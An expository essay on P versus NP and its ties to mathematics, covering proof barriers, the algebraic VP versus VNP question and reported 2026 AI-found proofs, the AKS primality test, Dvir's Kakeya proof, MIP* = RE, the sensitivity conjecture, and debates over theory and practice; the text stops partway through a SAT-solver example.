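In 2006 Avi Wigderson, a complexity theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, wrote a survey called *P, NP and Mathematics* for the International Congress of Mathematicians. He wrote that P versus NP had gained prominence among mathematicians over the previous decade, but that they still largely viewed it as a problem of computer science. He argued that it is also a problem about mathematics, one that mathematicians face every day.

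Mathematicians can ask whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a formal system such as the standard axioms of set theory. A computer can check a proposed proof line by line, so this problem is in NP if we measure running time against both n and the length of the statement. It is also NP-complete, because a satisfiable Boolean formula has a short proof that it is satisfiable, namely the values that satisfy it, so a fast way to detect short proofs would also solve satisfiability quickly.

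If P = NP, a computer could write the proof down too. It would check whether any proof of n symbols begins with the first symbol of the alphabet, then whether any begins with the second, and so on until the answer was yes. It would then keep that symbol and find the next one the same way. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, a proof of 10,000 symbols takes at most 500,000 checks. Gödel made this point in 1956, but Wigderson could add that the same algorithm would solve thousands of other problems.

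Some of those problems come from core areas of mathematics. Wigderson's examples included deciding whether an equation of the form Ax<sup>2</sup> + By + C = 0 has a solution in positive whole numbers, and whether a knot in a given three-dimensional space is the edge of a surface with at most g handles. Both are NP-complete, so a fast test for the equations would also give one for the knots.

All this concerns only the worst case, and the proofs mathematicians want may be easier to find. AI systems found many of them in 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow adds that even if P = NP, the algorithm might be too slow to use.

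### Three barriers

Mathematicians who took up the problem found that theorists already knew a good deal about which approaches would fail. Three theorems each rule out a whole family of proofs.

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved the earliest of these results in 1975. It uses an oracle, an imaginary attachment that tells a computer in one step whether any given string belongs to some fixed set. Theorists say that an argument "relativises" if it still works when every machine gets the same oracle. Hartmanis and Stearns's diagonal argument relativises, because whenever the simulated machine consults the oracle, the simulating machine can too. Baker, Gill and Solovay built one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. An argument that relativises would have to give the same answer with both oracles, so it cannot settle the question.

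Their oracle for P = NP is so powerful that guessing adds nothing. It answers a problem that is complete for polynomial memory, which means that the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and that every other such problem reduces to it. A machine with that much memory can simulate an NP machine that uses this oracle by trying the guesses one after another in the same space and working out the oracle's answers itself. So anything an NP machine can do with the oracle needs only polynomial memory, and a P machine can do it too by translating the problem and asking the oracle once.

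The other oracle tells a machine whether a given string is in a set B. For each n, the problem is whether B contains any string of n bits. An NP machine can guess the string and check it with one query. Baker, Gill and Solovay built B in stages, making one ordinary machine fail at each stage. Suppose a machine takes at most n<sup>3</sup> steps. For n = 20, it can query at most 8,000 of the 1,048,576 possible strings. They answer "no" to every query about a 20-bit string. If the machine then decides that B has no 20-bit string, they add one that it never queried. If it decides that B has one, they leave them all out. The machine is wrong in both cases, and they can go on to the next machine with an n large enough not to disturb anything already fixed.

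In the 1980s theorists tried Boolean circuits, partly to get away from simulation. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of "and", "or" and "not" gates that handles inputs of one length. Any polynomial-time algorithm yields circuits of polynomial size, so showing that some NP problem needs larger circuits would prove that P and NP differ. They proved strong lower bounds on the size of restricted kinds of circuit, such as those with only a few layers, but then progress stalled.

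Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why in *Natural Proofs* (1994). The known proofs tended to pick out a property that no function with small circuits has, then show that the hard function has it. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if a reasonable share of all Boolean functions have the property and a computer can check for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's truth table, which has 2<sup>n</sup> rows for n inputs.

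Such a property would break cryptography. Cryptographers believe that pseudorandom functions exist. Small circuits can compute these functions, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly tell them apart from random ones. A natural property would tell them apart, since random functions often have it and pseudorandom functions never do. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that any problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size. Unlike the oracle theorem, this result depends on an unproved assumption. The assumption is awkward for theorists to reject, since pseudorandom functions exist only if some problems are hard, which is what the theorists were trying to prove.

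By then theorists had found a technique that does not relativise. Arithmetisation replaces "x and y" with xy, "not x" with 1 − x, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. This turns a Boolean formula into a polynomial, which can be evaluated at numbers such as 2 or 17, where the formula has no meaning. The extra values make errors easy to catch, because two different polynomials of low degree agree at few points. In 1990 Adi Shamir used this to show that a powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true answer to a problem solvable with polynomial memory, by answering the checker's random questions. The proof does not relativise because it needs a formula to convert, and an oracle does not supply one. By combining arithmetisation with diagonalisation, theorists also proved some circuit lower bounds that avoided both barriers.

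Scott Aaronson and Wigderson showed in 2008 that this route could not settle P versus NP. They let machines consult a polynomial that extends the oracle's table of answers, because arithmetisation works with polynomials. The main results proved by arithmetisation then hold with oracles again, or "algebrise". But Aaronson and Wigderson also built oracles of this kind that rule out an algebrising proof of P = NP, and others that rule out one of P ≠ NP.

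These theorems raised the standing of P versus NP by giving exact reasons why certain approaches must fail, where before people could only point out that many clever people had failed. They also left would-be solvers with very little to try, though none of them suggests that the problem is unprovable.

### Determinant and permanent

One approach was to try a more algebraic version of the question. A 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. If the rows are (3, 1) and (2, 4), these are 10 and 14. For an n-by-n matrix, both combine n! products, each with one entry from every row and every column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them.

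This small difference determines whether Gaussian elimination works. A 20-by-20 determinant has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> products, but elimination computes the determinant with a few thousand multiplications. It subtracts multiples of one row from the others until everything below the diagonal is zero, and then multiplies the diagonal entries together. In the 2-by-2 case, subtracting c/a times the top row from the bottom row leaves (0, d − bc/a), and a × (d − bc/a) is ad − bc, the determinant. The subtraction changes the permanent, however, so elimination gives the wrong answer for it.

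In 1979 Leslie Valiant, then at Edinburgh, proved that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, even for matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1. He also suggested an algebraic setting in which it might be easier to prove that the permanent and the determinant differ in difficulty. An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants, uses only addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results any number of times. VP (the V is for Valiant) consists of the families of polynomials that have polynomially many variables, polynomial degree, and circuits with polynomially many gates. The determinant is in VP because it can be computed efficiently without the divisions used in Gaussian elimination.

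A polynomial in VNP is formed by taking a polynomial in VP that has some extra variables, substituting every combination of 0s and 1s for them, and adding up the results. For the 2-by-2 permanent, one extra variable e is enough. The polynomial e × ad + (1 − e) × bc gives bc when e is 0 and ad when e is 1, and these add up to the permanent. With m extra variables, the sum has 2<sup>m</sup> terms, which resemble the possible solutions to an NP problem. Valiant proved that the permanent is complete for VNP, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. In those systems, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant. In all others, VP ≠ VNP means that no circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent.

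One can also ask how large a determinant is needed to express a permanent. For a 2-by-2 matrix, changing the sign of the top-right entry turns one into the other. No change of signs works for 3-by-3 matrices, and the smallest determinant that equals the 3-by-3 permanent is 7 by 7. Bruno Grenet's construction expresses any n-by-n permanent as a determinant of size 2<sup>n</sup> − 1. The best lower bound was only n<sup>2</sup>/2 for a long time, until a paper in the *OpenAI Math Collection* proved a cubic one in October 2026.

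Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni applied much more advanced mathematics to this question in 2001 with geometric complexity theory. They treated the determinant as a point in the space of all polynomials of its degree. Linear changes of variable move this point, and the points it can reach form a region. If the permanent equals a small determinant, then the permanent, multiplied by a power of an extra variable to make the degrees match, lies in that region or on its boundary.

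Representation theory, which studies how groups act on vector spaces, splits the algebraic functions on such a region into standard pieces. If some piece occurs more often for the permanent than for the determinant, the permanent cannot lie in the determinant's region. The programme gave algebraic geometers and representation theorists a reason to work on complexity, and some did. Its simplest version looked for pieces that occur for the permanent and not at all for the determinant. In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that this version could not work.

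### The proofs of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP that an internal research version of Claude had found and written up. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page text and about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's Lean version runs to about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The previous record for circuits computing the permanent, about n<sup>2</sup> log n gates, had stood for over forty years, according to the same article.

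Anthropic's theorem gives a lower bound of 2<sup>L</sup> gates for any algebraic circuit that computes the n-by-n permanent, where L is a constant times (log n)<sup>4/3</sup>. If we ignore the constant and take logarithms to base 2, the bound equals n raised to the power (log n)<sup>1/3</sup>. This exponent is 2 when n is 256, 3 when n is about 134 million, and 4 only when n is 2<sup>64</sup>. It grows very slowly but without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds n<sup>100</sup> and every other fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known circuits have about 2<sup>n</sup> gates, far more than either bound requires.

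Neither proof used geometric complexity theory, although the same bound applies to the size of the determinant, the problem that theory was designed to solve. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a theory Strassen developed for matrix multiplication to split the problem into two cases. It handles one with a rank argument and the other with diagonalisation. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought OpenAI's method looked similar. Diagonalisation, which he called "the oldest trick in the book", should let both proofs get past the natural-proofs barrier, but he could not yet explain how they get past an algebraic form of relativisation.

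The mathematics that had drawn geometers into the subject turned out to be unnecessary for its first big target, VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow could not say what this means for the geometric programme, but he called the result the most important in complexity that year, ahead of many other strong ones.

### Why P versus NP is still open

An algebraic circuit is a weak kind of computer. It can add and multiply, but it cannot read the individual bits of a number or choose its next step by comparing two values. It also has to produce the right polynomial, whereas a Boolean circuit only has to be right on 0s and 1s. For example, x and x<sup>2</sup> are different polynomials, but they agree when x is 0 or 1. So a proof that an algebraic circuit needs many steps does not prove that a Boolean circuit does.

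Computational Complexity gives an example of how wide the difference may be. Deciding whether any input makes a Boolean circuit output "true" is NP-complete, even for circuits with two layers. The matching question for a circuit in VP is whether its polynomial is nonzero, and evaluating the polynomial at random values is a quick test. If each variable takes a random value from N possibilities, a nonzero polynomial of degree d evaluates to zero with probability at most d/N. For degree 100 and a million possible values, the chance that a single trial gives the wrong answer is at most 1 in 10,000.

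The new theorem does not imply even its closest Boolean counterpart, which says that polynomial-size circuits with only about (log n)<sup>2</sup> layers cannot count the solutions to NP problems. Proving that counterpart would be a major result, though a weaker one than proving that NP problems need large circuits. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) notes that the only known implication runs the other way, from a strong form of P ≠ NP to VP ≠ VNP. The algebraic theorem completes a step that theorists expected to need.

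In early December 2026, P versus NP was the only one of Smale's three greatest problems still open. Grigori Perelman had proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002–2003, and on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) counts 17.4 million lines of Lean in the proof. Fortnow, who runs a blog about complexity, now ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in all of mathematics, though he invited readers to disagree.

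There have been many attempts to settle P versus NP. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents work on the problem and every claim has to pass a check in Lean. After about twenty hours the agents had proved 457 lemmas, but none showed that an answer was any closer. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports speculation that AI companies are withholding important results, but nobody has published a proof either way.

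Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. In his December post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow wrote that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine, because there are no good approaches for a language model to build on. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP had fallen from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each clause has only three parts. The proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96. A day later, after OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

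Fortnow has good reason for pessimism, since no known technique handles the full power of a computer. But Basu and Sabin say that many computer scientists had thought VP ≠ VNP was well out of reach too. One of Fortnow's readers raised a similar objection using the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, which must once have looked as hopeless as ruling out every possible algorithm. Mathematicians eventually did it with methods that did not exist when Kepler posed the problem.

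## Computer scientists solve mathematicians' problems

P versus NP came from computer science, and mathematicians had to learn to care about it. Computer scientists have also answered questions that mathematicians asked first, about prime numbers in 2002, the geometry of lines in 2008 and infinite-dimensional algebras in 2020. If theoretical computer science won its standing by being useful to mathematicians, these results should be among the best evidence.

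### Testing for primes

In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss ranked telling primes from composite numbers among the most important and useful problems in arithmetic (Bornemann, *PRIMES Is in P*, 2003). Dividing n by every number up to √n shows whether n is prime, but for a 100-digit number that may take 10<sup>50</sup> divisions. Gary Miller found a polynomial-time test in 1975, but its correctness depended on a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which stayed unproved until November 2026. Other fast tests relied on random choices.

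Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena (2004), in *PRIMES is in P*, gave the first polynomial-time test that needs neither random choices nor an unproved hypothesis. It starts from an identity. If a and n have no common factor, then n is prime exactly when (X + a)<sup>n</sup> and X<sup>n</sup> + a have the same coefficients modulo n. For n = 5 and a = 1,

(X + 1)<sup>5</sup> = X<sup>5</sup> + 5X<sup>4</sup> + 10X<sup>3</sup> + 10X<sup>2</sup> + 5X + 1.

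All the middle coefficients are multiples of 5, so modulo 5 only X<sup>5</sup> + 1 is left. For n = 6 the middle coefficients are 6, 15, 20, 15 and 6. Modulo 6 these become 0, 3, 2, 3 and 0, so 6 is not prime.

This test is always right, but it is even slower than trial division because (X + a)<sup>n</sup> has n + 1 coefficients. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena therefore keep only the remainder after division by X<sup>r</sup> − 1, for a small r. This means replacing X<sup>r</sup> with 1, so every exponent falls below r and at most r coefficients remain. With n = 6 and r = 4, (X + 1)<sup>6</sup> becomes 2X<sup>3</sup> + 4X<sup>2</sup> + 4, while X<sup>6</sup> + 1 becomes X<sup>2</sup> + 1. They differ, so the shorter test also shows that 6 is composite.

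Every prime passes the shorter test, but so do some composite numbers for particular values of a and r. To rule these out, the algorithm repeats the test with different values of a. Before doing so, it checks that n is not a power of a smaller number. It then picks an r for which the powers n, n<sup>2</sup>, n<sup>3</sup>, … take more than (log<sub>2</sub>n)<sup>2</sup> steps to reach 1 modulo r. Some r no larger than about (log<sub>2</sub>n)<sup>5</sup> always works. After checking that n has no factor from 2 to r, the algorithm runs the shorter test for each a from 1 to roughly √r × log<sub>2</sub>n.

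Agrawal and his students proved that only primes pass by counting one set of polynomials in two ways. Suppose n passes every test, and let p be a prime factor of n. Modulo p and X<sup>r</sup> − 1, raising X + a to the power n has the same effect as replacing X with X<sup>n</sup>. The same is true of the power p, because p is prime, and therefore of n/p and any product of these exponents. It is also true for every polynomial f that is a product of factors X + a.

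Let t be the number of different remainders that these exponents leave modulo r. Suppose n is not a power of p. Then the exponents (n/p)<sup>i</sup>p<sup>j</sup> with i and j up to √t are all different. There are more than t of them, so two, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, leave the same remainder. Since X<sup>r</sup> counts as 1, replacing X with X<sup>m<sub>1</sub></sup> or with X<sup>m<sub>2</sub></sup> gives the same result, so f<sup>m<sub>1</sub></sup> = f<sup>m<sub>2</sub></sup> for every f. Every f therefore solves the same equation of degree at most n<sup>√t</sup>, which has at most n<sup>√t</sup> solutions in the finite field where the proof takes place. But r and the range of a are large enough to produce more than n<sup>√t</sup> different polynomials f. So n must be a power of p, and because the algorithm has already ruled out higher powers, n = p.

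The idea came out of complexity theory. Around 1999, Manindra Agrawal and Somenath Biswas were looking for a randomised way to check whether two polynomials are equal, and they tried their method on an identity that holds only for primes. Fortnow argued on the blog Computational Complexity in 2004 that the later proof belongs to complexity theory because it removes the randomness from such an algorithm.

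Number theorists reacted quickly. The three sent a nine-page draft to fifteen experts on Sunday 4 August 2002, and on Monday the number theorist Carl Pomerance checked it and held a seminar on it. Agrawal told Bornemann, "I never imagined that our result will be of much interest to traditional mathematicians". He and his students planned to rewrite the paper in a more "mathematical" way for the *Annals of Mathematics*, which published it in 2004. The paper won prizes in both theoretical computer science and discrete mathematics. The algorithm had little practical value. In early 2003 Bornemann estimated that it would take a couple of days to prove a 512-bit number prime, which an existing method could do in a couple of seconds.

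### Lines in every direction

A Kakeya set in ordinary space contains a line segment of length one in every direction. It can have zero volume, but the Kakeya conjecture is that its fractal dimension must still equal the dimension of the space. The conjecture is important in the study of waves and in number theory. In the 1990s the analyst Thomas Wolff proposed an easier version in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime q.

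In this version a point is a list of n numbers modulo q, so there are q<sup>n</sup> points. The line through b in direction y consists of the q points b + ay, where a takes every value modulo q. Wolff asked whether a set K that contains a line in every direction must contain at least some fraction of all the points, where the fraction may depend on n but not on q.

This is easy in the plane. With q = 5 there are 25 points and six directions, and lines in different directions meet in exactly one point. The first line has five points, the second adds at least four new ones, the third at least three, and so on, for a total of at least 15. In three or more dimensions, lines in different directions may not meet, and this way of counting gives a much weaker bound. For general n, the best bound before 2008 was about q<sup>4n/7</sup>.

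Dvir (2008), in *On the size of Kakeya sets in finite fields*, used polynomials instead. Zeev Dvir was in the computer science department of the Weizmann Institute in Israel. His first version fell slightly short of q<sup>n</sup>, and the mathematicians Noga Alon and Terence Tao noticed how to get the full bound. Their version of the proof has four steps:

1. A polynomial in n variables of degree at most q − 1 has M coefficients, where M = q(q+1)…(q+n−1)/n!. Suppose K has fewer than M points. Requiring the polynomial to be zero at a point of K puts one linear equation on its coefficients. There are fewer equations than coefficients, so some polynomial P, not identically zero, is zero on all of K.
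2. Let d be the degree of P, and let P<sub>d</sub> be the part of P made up of its terms of degree d. P can't be a constant, since it is zero on K, so d is at least 1.
3. Choose any direction y. K contains a line b + ay, so P(b + ay) is zero for all q values of a. As a polynomial in a, it has degree at most q − 1, and a nonzero polynomial of that degree has at most q − 1 roots. So all its coefficients are zero. The coefficient of a<sup>d</sup> is P<sub>d</sub>(y), so P<sub>d</sub>(y) = 0.
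4. This holds for every y, so P<sub>d</sub> is zero at every point of the space. But a nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero on at most a fraction d/q of the points, and d is less than q. This is a contradiction, so K has at least M points.

M is at least q<sup>n</sup>/n!, which answers Wolff's question. For the plane with q = 5, M is 15, the same as the direct count. Step 4 uses a standard tool of complexity theory, the fact that lets a computer test algebraic circuits at random values, but the whole proof needs only undergraduate algebra. Fraser (2025), in *Fourier analytic properties of Kakeya sets in finite fields*, cites the published version in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society*, another of the most selective journals. Dvir thanked Wigderson for encouraging him to work on the problem, and the two soon used Kakeya sets to study how to purify imperfect random bits.

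The original Kakeya problem took much longer to solve than the model problem that Dvir solved. *Rotating needles in space* (Tao, 2026) describes the work that led to Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl's proof in three dimensions. Wang won a Fields Medal in July 2026. That October, an OpenAI model proved a conjecture about waves that implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key to the proof was a new differential equation.

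### A game that refuted Connes's conjecture

In 1976 Alain Connes asked whether finite matrices can approximate, in a precise sense, every von Neumann algebra of a certain important type. These algebras consist of operators, which are like matrices but may be infinite. The answer is no, and it came from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a checker questions an untrustworthy prover, as in Shamir's 1990 theorem.

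Two provers who cannot communicate are more useful to a checker than one, much as it helps to question suspects separately. Suppose they claim that a graph's vertices can be split into two sides so that at least 90 percent of the edges cross between them. The checker picks a random edge, separately picks one of its two ends at random for each prover, and asks each prover which side that vertex is on. It accepts if the provers give the same answer about the same vertex, or different answers about different vertices. If the claim is true, they can pass at least 95 percent of the time. If every split has at most 60 percent of the edges crossing, they pass at most 90 percent of the time. The checker reads only one bit from each prover, however large the graph is.

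Provers who share entangled quantum particles can coordinate better. In the CHSH game, a referee sends a random bit to each of two provers, who cannot communicate. Each replies with a bit, and they win if their replies differ when both received 1 and match otherwise. Without entanglement, they can win at most 75 percent of the time, which they can achieve by always answering 0. With entanglement, they can win about 85 percent of the time.

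Quantum theory offers two ways to model such players. In the first, each player measures a separate part of a shared system. In the second, they measure the same system, and the only condition is that the order of their measurements doesn't matter. The mathematician Boris Tsirelson asked whether, apart from limiting cases, the two models always allow the same results. Earlier work had shown that they would if Connes's conjecture were true.

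Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\* = RE*, proved that the two models don't agree. If they did, a computer could estimate the best chance of winning any game. It would alternate between searching larger and larger strategies of the first kind, which give lower bounds, and running a known series of calculations that gives upper bounds for the second. The bounds would eventually meet. But Ji and colleagues showed how to turn any Turing machine into a game that players can win with probability as close to 1 as they like if the machine eventually stops, and at most ½ if it never does. Estimating the chance of winning would reveal whether the machine stops, which no algorithm can do for every machine. So the two models differ, and Connes's conjecture is false.

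To build the game, Ji and colleagues began with a simple family of games. In game n, the checker runs the machine for n steps and accepts if it has stopped. They found a way to compress a family so that new game n has the same outcome as old game 2<sup>n</sup> but takes the checker far less work. They do this partly by having the players produce their own questions by measuring entangled particles, while the checker tests that they did so honestly. After one compression, game n covers 2<sup>n</sup> steps of the machine, and after two it covers 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup>. They then defined a family that is its own compression, and so covers any number of steps.

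In the title, MIP\* is the class of problems that a checker can decide with entangled provers. RE is the class of problems for which a Turing machine can eventually confirm every "yes" answer, though it may run forever when the answer is "no". Lin (2025) proved in *MIPco = coRE* that players of the second kind give the reverse class, in which a machine can confirm every "no". Lin also notes that Ji and colleagues' explicit example of a game where the models differ has about 10<sup>20</sup> questions and answers, too many for a laboratory experiment.

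Von Neumann had helped to found this branch of analysis, and a theorem about Turing machines had now settled one of its long-standing questions.

### A mathematician settles the sensitivity conjecture

Mathematicians have also helped computer scientists. Computer scientists measure how easily changing a Boolean function's input changes its output. The function's sensitivity is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the output if flipped alone. Its block sensitivity instead counts non-overlapping groups of bits that would each change the output if the whole group were flipped. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy conjectured around 1990 that block sensitivity is at most some fixed power of sensitivity. Theorists already knew that block sensitivity was closely related to several other measures, such as how many bits an algorithm must read, so a proof would relate sensitivity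 to all of them.

In 1992 Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial translated the question into geometry. If more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube are coloured, how many coloured neighbours must at least one coloured corner have? When exactly half are coloured, no two coloured corners need be neighbours. Four mathematicians had already studied this problem in 1988, without the computing application, and found a lower bound of about ½ log<sub>2</sub>n. *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Huang, 2019) raised the bound to √n, which is the best possible. For n = 100, that is 10 neighbours instead of about 3.3.

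Hao Huang, of Emory University's mathematics department, used a matrix A with a row and a column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if its two corners are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Huang chose the signs so that the two routes between opposite corners of any square face cancel. This makes A<sup>2</sup> equal to n times the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue of A (a number by which A stretches some vector) is √n or −√n. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of A's diagonal entries, which is zero, so half of them are √n.

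The next step is to delete the rows and columns of the uncoloured corners. There are fewer than 2<sup>n−1</sup> of these, and by a theorem of Cauchy's, each deletion removes at most one of the 2<sup>n−1</sup> eigenvalues equal to √n. The largest remaining eigenvalue is therefore at least √n. It also can't exceed the largest number of nonzero entries in a row, which is the largest number of coloured neighbours of any coloured corner.

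Combined with earlier results, this shows that block sensitivity is at most the fourth power of sensitivity. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof, which is seven pages long according to the references in *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (2019). In October 2026 the *OpenAI Math Collection* added an example in which block sensitivity grows faster than the square of sensitivity, so the smallest power that works is more than 2.

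### Prizes, posts and the Congress

Mathematical institutions began honouring theoretical computer science well before 2002. Tarjan won the first Nevanlinna Prize, for 1982, but martial law in Poland delayed that year's Congress and the award ceremony until August 1983. The International Mathematical Union later renamed the prize the Abacus Medal. The Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to Four of World's Top Mathematicians* (2026) names Shayan Oveis Gharan of the University of Washington as the latest winner. The Congress now has a section for lectures on the mathematics of computer science, as it does for subjects such as number theory and topology. In 2006, Wigderson gave one of the plenary lectures, which are for the whole Congress.

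The Institute for Advanced Study employed computer builders long before it appointed a computer scientist to its mathematics faculty. Von Neumann and a group of engineers started work on a machine there in late 1945, according to the Institute's *Electronic Computer Project (ECP)*. The project ended soon after his death in 1957. Wigderson joined the School of Mathematics in 1999 and built up a group that almost everyone in the field has visited, according to the chair of the Abel Prize committee, quoted in Communications of the ACM. At a 2014 conference there, Aaronson joked that the Institute was one of the few places where he did not have to apologise for being a theorist rather than an engineer, Town Topics' *Institute Conference on Computation Pays Tribute to Turing, von Neumann* (2014) reported.

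Endre Szemerédi won the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2012 for work in discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science. László Lovász and Wigderson shared it in 2021. Lovász helped invent the LLL algorithm, published in 1982, which was meant for the geometry of numbers but became a basis for cryptography. Wigderson and his collaborators showed that if sufficiently hard problems exist, any randomised algorithm can be made deterministic with little loss of speed. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena did this for prime testing without that assumption.

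Computer scientists probably didn't have to solve mathematicians' problems before mathematicians recognized their field, since Knuth's Congress lecture, the Nevanlinna Prize, Smale's list, Wigderson's post and the Clay prize all came before the prime test. Earlier results may have helped, including Karatsuba's multiplication method and the LLL algorithm. But Smale and the Clay advisers chose P versus NP for the question itself. Computer scientists hadn't solved it, and studying it hadn't led them to solve any great older problem. The three later theorems probably brought in mathematicians who had no interest in P versus NP. But these theorems are among the field's best successes, so they don't show how often its methods help mathematicians.

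When a leading journal accepted Dvir's proof, its editors were recognising an answer to Wolff's question, and they would presumably have accepted the same proof from a topologist. A permanent professorship or a regular section at the Congress is a stronger commitment to theoretical computer science, because universities and organisers must keep finding people and results to fill it. Even this recognition goes to the mathematical part of computing. The Abacus Medal, for example, is for mathematical contributions to computer science, so a brilliant compiler or operating system would not qualify.

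Many of the people honoured, including Szemerédi, Lovász, Knuth and Cook, were mathematicians by training. In those four cases, mathematicians were partly recognising other mathematicians. Tarjan's doctorate was in computer science, and Agrawal and Dvir worked in computer science departments. Kayal and Saxena had competed for India at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but studied computer science because the job prospects were better. Wigderson was the first Abel laureate with a doctorate in computer science, 39 years after Tarjan's prize.

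## What the mathematical route cost, and disputes over what the proofs show

Theory helped computing win money as well as prizes. Thomas Keenan, an official at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), recalled that computer science had got its name "without much science in it", so he and his colleagues decided that "to be a science you had to have theory". The NSF began a programme for theoretical computer science in about 1970 and had supported nearly 400 projects in computational theory by 1980, according to the National Research Council, which quotes Keenan. He and his colleagues also encouraged applicants in every other area of computing to include some theory in their proposals. This gave researchers a motive to add theory whether or not a project needed it, though Keenan's account doesn't show how many did.

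Theory took little money from practical work. Its share of the NSF's computing budget fell from 20 percent in 1973 to 7 percent in 1996, while its funding rose slightly, from $6.1 million to $6.9 million in 1996 dollars. The whole budget must therefore have grown from about $30 million to nearly $100 million in the same dollars. If the mathematical route had serious drawbacks, they were in what theorists chose to study and how people interpreted their theorems.

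### Theory and practice

In a talk in the early 1970s, Knuth said that theory had so far done more harm than good. Random-number generation, which took up half a volume of his textbook, shows how a correct theorem can do harm.

A common kind of generator multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds another constant, and keeps the remainder after division by m. Over the generator's full cycle, the correlation between successive numbers is at most about 1/a + a/m. This bound is smallest when a is near √m, which suggests choosing such a multiplier, but the theorem covers only pairs of neighbours. IBM's generator RANDU used m = 2<sup>31</sup>, whose square root is about 46,000, and a = 65,539. The square of 65,539 leaves the same remainder as 6 × 65,539 − 9 when divided by m. So each number was six times the last one minus nine times the one before, apart from multiples of m. If we plot every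 three successive numbers as a point in a cube, the points all lie on just 15 planes.

In 1996, theorists argued openly about their field's relation to practice. A committee on the future of the field, chaired by Karp, thought it "essential to strengthen our communication with the rest of computer science" and to have more effect on applications (quoted in Computational Complexity, *Karp v Wigderson 20 Years Later*, 2016). Goldreich and Wigderson (1996) replied that theorists should concentrate on the theory of computing and be free to do so. In the full version of their essay, they objected to treating the field as "an engineering subcontractor".

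Goldreich and Wigderson blamed some of the gloom among theorists on unrealistic hopes. The field's founders had not imagined how hard its central questions would be, and some theorists were frustrated that they still did not understand efficient computation. But Goldreich and Wigderson also wrote that mathematicians increasingly respected the field because these questions were so hard.

At a business meeting that year, one side wanted implementing an algorithm to earn as much credit as inventing it. Someone on the other side joked that the implementer should go first. Twenty years later, Lance Fortnow thought the joke was Wigderson's, but Oded Goldreich attributed it to Hartmanis.

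Fortnow judged that papers at the main theory conferences rarely affected real computing, and that theorists had played no major part in the growth of machine learning. Several of his readers disagreed and pointed to cryptography, video streaming and the algorithms behind cloud services. Goldreich said the argument had been about proportions, since he and Wigderson had objected only to making applications compulsory.

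*Strategic Directions for Research in Theory of Computing* (Condon, Fich and colleagues, 1996) recommended more experiments, because a model may leave out factors that matter in practice. It gave the example of linear programming, for which Narendra Karmarkar published a new polynomial-time method in 1984. Practitioners largely ignored the method until he produced results suggesting that it was fast on real problems. By 1996 every major commercial package included a method of this kind, alongside the older simplex method.

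### Why SAT solvers work

Satisfiability, or SAT, was the first problem that Cook proved NP-complete. Savage, Selman and Smith wrote in *History and Contributions of Theoretical Computer Science* that unless P = NP, nobody would ever get exact solutions to NP-complete problems of realistic size. But SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true, now do this routinely. Vardi (2014) reports in *Boolean Satisfiability* that they handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. For example, an engineer with two circuit designs can write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes their outputs differ. If the solver proves the formula unsatisfiable, the designs are equivalent.

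A simple solver guesses a value for one variable at a time. After each guess, it looks for clauses in which every part but one is false, since the remaining part then has to be true. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and changes its latest guess. Modern solvers also work out why the contradiction happened and add the reason to the formula as a new clause. Take these four clauses from a larger formula:

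(not a or not b or c), (not b or not c), (b or e) and (b or not e).

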